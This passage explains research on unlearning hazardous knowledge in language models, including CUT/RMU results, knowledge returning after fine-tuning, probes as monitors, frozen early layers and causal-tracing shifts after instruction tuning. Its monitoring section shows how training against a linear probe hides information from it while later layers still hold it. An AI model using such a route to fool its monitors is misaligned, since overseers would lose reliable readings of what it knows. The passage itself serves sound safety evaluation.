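Here $x_f$ is a text to forget, $x_r$ is a text to retain, $u$ is a random vector of length 1, $c$ sets how far to push the state, $\alpha$ weights the second term, and $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the state in an unchanged copy of the model. Li and colleagues found it was enough to update the layer where the loss is computed and the two layers before it, and they updated only the MLP weights in those layers.

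The table gives accuracy before and after CUT, in percent. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

Changing three layers therefore removed most of the measurable knowledge while lowering average performance only slightly. Performance fell much more on neighbouring subjects. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on an ordinary virology test fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, although its accuracy on college biology barely changed, from 65.3% to 64.6%. Li and colleagues point out that their retained texts came from Wikipedia, so training on them couldn't precisely target the virology the model should keep.

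This pattern could occur even if the three layers don't store the forgotten facts. If the states for any text about viruses become useless, the model can't answer questions about viruses even if the weights of its later layers still contain the answers. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with country names had a similar ambiguity.

The choice of layer is mostly empirical. Li and colleagues searched from the third layer to the last. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) placed the loss at layer 7 and trained layers 5 to 7, which are in the first quarter of a 32-layer model such as Zephyr-7B. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) tried layers 3 and 17 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and settled on layer 3. This is weak evidence for early layers because the search covered only two layers and also varied other settings. Most combinations of layer and settings had no effect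 or badly damaged the model's general ability.

### Whether the knowledge returns

If unlearning had removed the facts from the weights, a little further training on other material shouldn't bring them back. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning after CUT restored performance on the cybersecurity questions. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested several methods, including RMU, and recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from pretraining after every method that had left the model's other abilities largely intact. Most of the information was evidently still in the weights. A loss at layer 7 would leave it there if later layers held it, but the experiment doesn't show which layers did.

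Guo, Syed and colleagues used a similar test on their edits to facts about athletes. They retrained the edited models on some of the original facts and measured how much of the rest returned. Up to 63% of the forgotten information returned after edits chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Causal tracing is again the comparison that most favours the lookup layers. In their appendix, they describe the results of editing the whole model, all MLP layers or randomly chosen components as "competitive". On CounterFact, no more than 7% returned after any method, so the test could barely distinguish the methods.

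Newer papers disagree about whether milder retraining restores forgotten knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on harmless data tends to restore forgotten content even when the data doesn't contain it. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge removed with a method called JensUn++ did not resurface after benign training in three models, the largest of them Qwen3.5-9B. The second result is encouraging, but it doesn't cover deliberate attempts to recover the information, such as Deeb and Roger's.

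*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower accuracy than RMU on the hazardous questions in Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, with slightly higher MMLU scores. This is a better trade-off on the standard measures, but a low score straight after unlearning doesn't prove that the knowledge has been removed. RMU also did well on those measures, and most of the knowledge came back.

### Probes as monitors

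A probe used only to monitor a model can detect some of what an output test misses. Guo, Syed and colleagues trained probes on athletes whose facts they had not edited, then applied them to the edited athletes. After edits chosen by causal tracing, the probes still identified the original sport from some early layers with almost 100% accuracy. After edits to the lookup layers, they identified it much less often. This difference is partly expected, because the lookup-layer edits change the early layers directly, and in Gemma-2-9B some less targeted methods did about as well as those edits.

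Low probe accuracy is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer after CUT and found accuracy only slightly above chance, which they took as evidence that the method had done more than hide the knowledge. But CUT updated only three layers, and the layers below them produce exactly the same states as before. Any low accuracy there must have been just as low in the original model, so it can't show that anything was removed. In the layers above, the disrupted states could make the probes fail even if the weights still held the facts. The cybersecurity knowledge returned after fine-tuning, which suggests that some of the weights still held it.

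Training against the probe would make its reading less trustworthy. Suppose a linear probe with weights $w$ gives the score $w^{\top}h$. The smallest change to $h$ that brings the score to zero is

$$h' = h - \frac{w^{\top}h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

With $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, the new state is $(0, 4)$. The probe now detects nothing, but the second coordinate is unchanged, so later layers can still use any copy of the information there. A monitor therefore works best if training never uses its score.

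### Freezing the bottom layers

An engineer can hold the early layers fixed while the rest of the model learns. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested this as a way to stop new training from damaging old abilities. They trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and a university. They then taught it to answer questions about these people, and after that about 20,000 new ones.

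Within the first 150 steps of training on the new task, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. When Zheng and colleagues then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions, it answered nearly all of the other half correctly. Accuracy on that other half still recovered to 96% when they retrained the model at the end of the new task. They conclude that the model had kept most of the facts but lost task alignment, their term for the ability to apply those facts to the old task.

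Zheng and colleagues found that freezing the bottom layers raised final accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried that stored no old data reached at most 22%. But 44% is still far below the 96% that brief retraining could recover, so changes higher in the model must also have mattered. They support the method with a proof for a stack of linear layers, which is much simpler than a transformer.

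The experiment is evidence that fine-tuning changes early layers, since freezing the bottom layers could hardly have helped if they barely changed. Zheng and colleagues also compared hidden states during training and found that shifts in the states' main direction seemed to begin in the bottom layers and spread upward. After the first 150 steps, the weights in these layers, including the embeddings, changed in a clearly different direction than they had for the old task.

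Many tasks depend on the same early layers, so a training signal applied there to help one task may disrupt others, even if no facts are lost.

Freezing the early layers would give a monitor a stable reference. If the embeddings and the first eight layers stay fixed, the state at layer 8 for a given text never changes, so a probe trained there will always give the same reading for that text. For the same reason, the probe can't detect anything the model learns in later layers.

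### A traced peak that moves after instruction tuning

Even if early states stay readable, the layers that matter most for recalling facts may shift. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses causal tracing on the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models to choose layers for editing. It reports each indirect effect as a share of the total effect. The table gives the layer with the strongest indirect effect at the last subject token and the six-layer range the paper selects for editing, counting layers from zero.

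| Model | Layers | Peak, base | Peak, tuned | Range, base | Range, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 8 (0.83) | 14 (1.11) | 6–11 | 12–17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4 (0.28) | 4 (0.34) | 2–7 | 3–8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 11 (0.34) | 12 (0.31) | 8–13 | 9–14 |

In Qwen3 8B, the tracing peak moves from 22% of the way up the base model to 39% of the way up the tuned one, outside the first third. The two editing ranges don't overlap, so an engineer who used the base model's trace to choose which layers of the tuned model to train would miss every layer that a new trace would select.

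But tuning barely changed the effect at the early site, layer 8, which went from 0.83 to 0.81. The effect at layer 14 rose from 0.70 to 1.11, which suggests that tuning strengthened a later region that was already important. A clean state at layer 14 also includes what layer 8 contributed, so the higher peak doesn't show that the facts moved there.

The size of the shift is also uncertain. Kwon and colleagues started with 100 prompts per model, but only 48 were usable for the base version of Qwen3 8B and 41 for the tuned one, and the two sets may differ. A prompt was usable if corrupting the name lowered the answer's probability by more than one percentage point. Small drops can produce large scores. If the probability falls from 3.0% to 1.8% and restoring a state raises it to 4.8%, the score is 2.5. A few such prompts could noticeably raise the average for one layer.

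Post-training also affects what an edit has to preserve. Kwon and colleagues estimated a model's existing keys from text the tuned model had generated, instead of the usual Wikipedia sample. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, Qwen3 8B scored 79.9% on the mathematics problems of GSM8K with this estimate, compared with 10.9% with the Wikipedia one. This doesn't prove that tuning changed the keys, because the generated text also contained code and mathematics, which Wikipedia mostly lacks. In OLMo-2, a sample matching the original pretraining data also helped, raising the GSM8K score after 2,000 MEMIT edits from 35.2% to 48.5%.

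The best evidence for stability concerns words and names. Instruction tuning barely changed the lexeme probes' results for Llama 3.1 8B or the entity cells of Qwen2.5-7B. Neither result rules out a shift like the one in Qwen3 8B, because a model can still identify Merkel in the same early layer after tuning changes how much the middle layers contribute to recalling her mother tongue.
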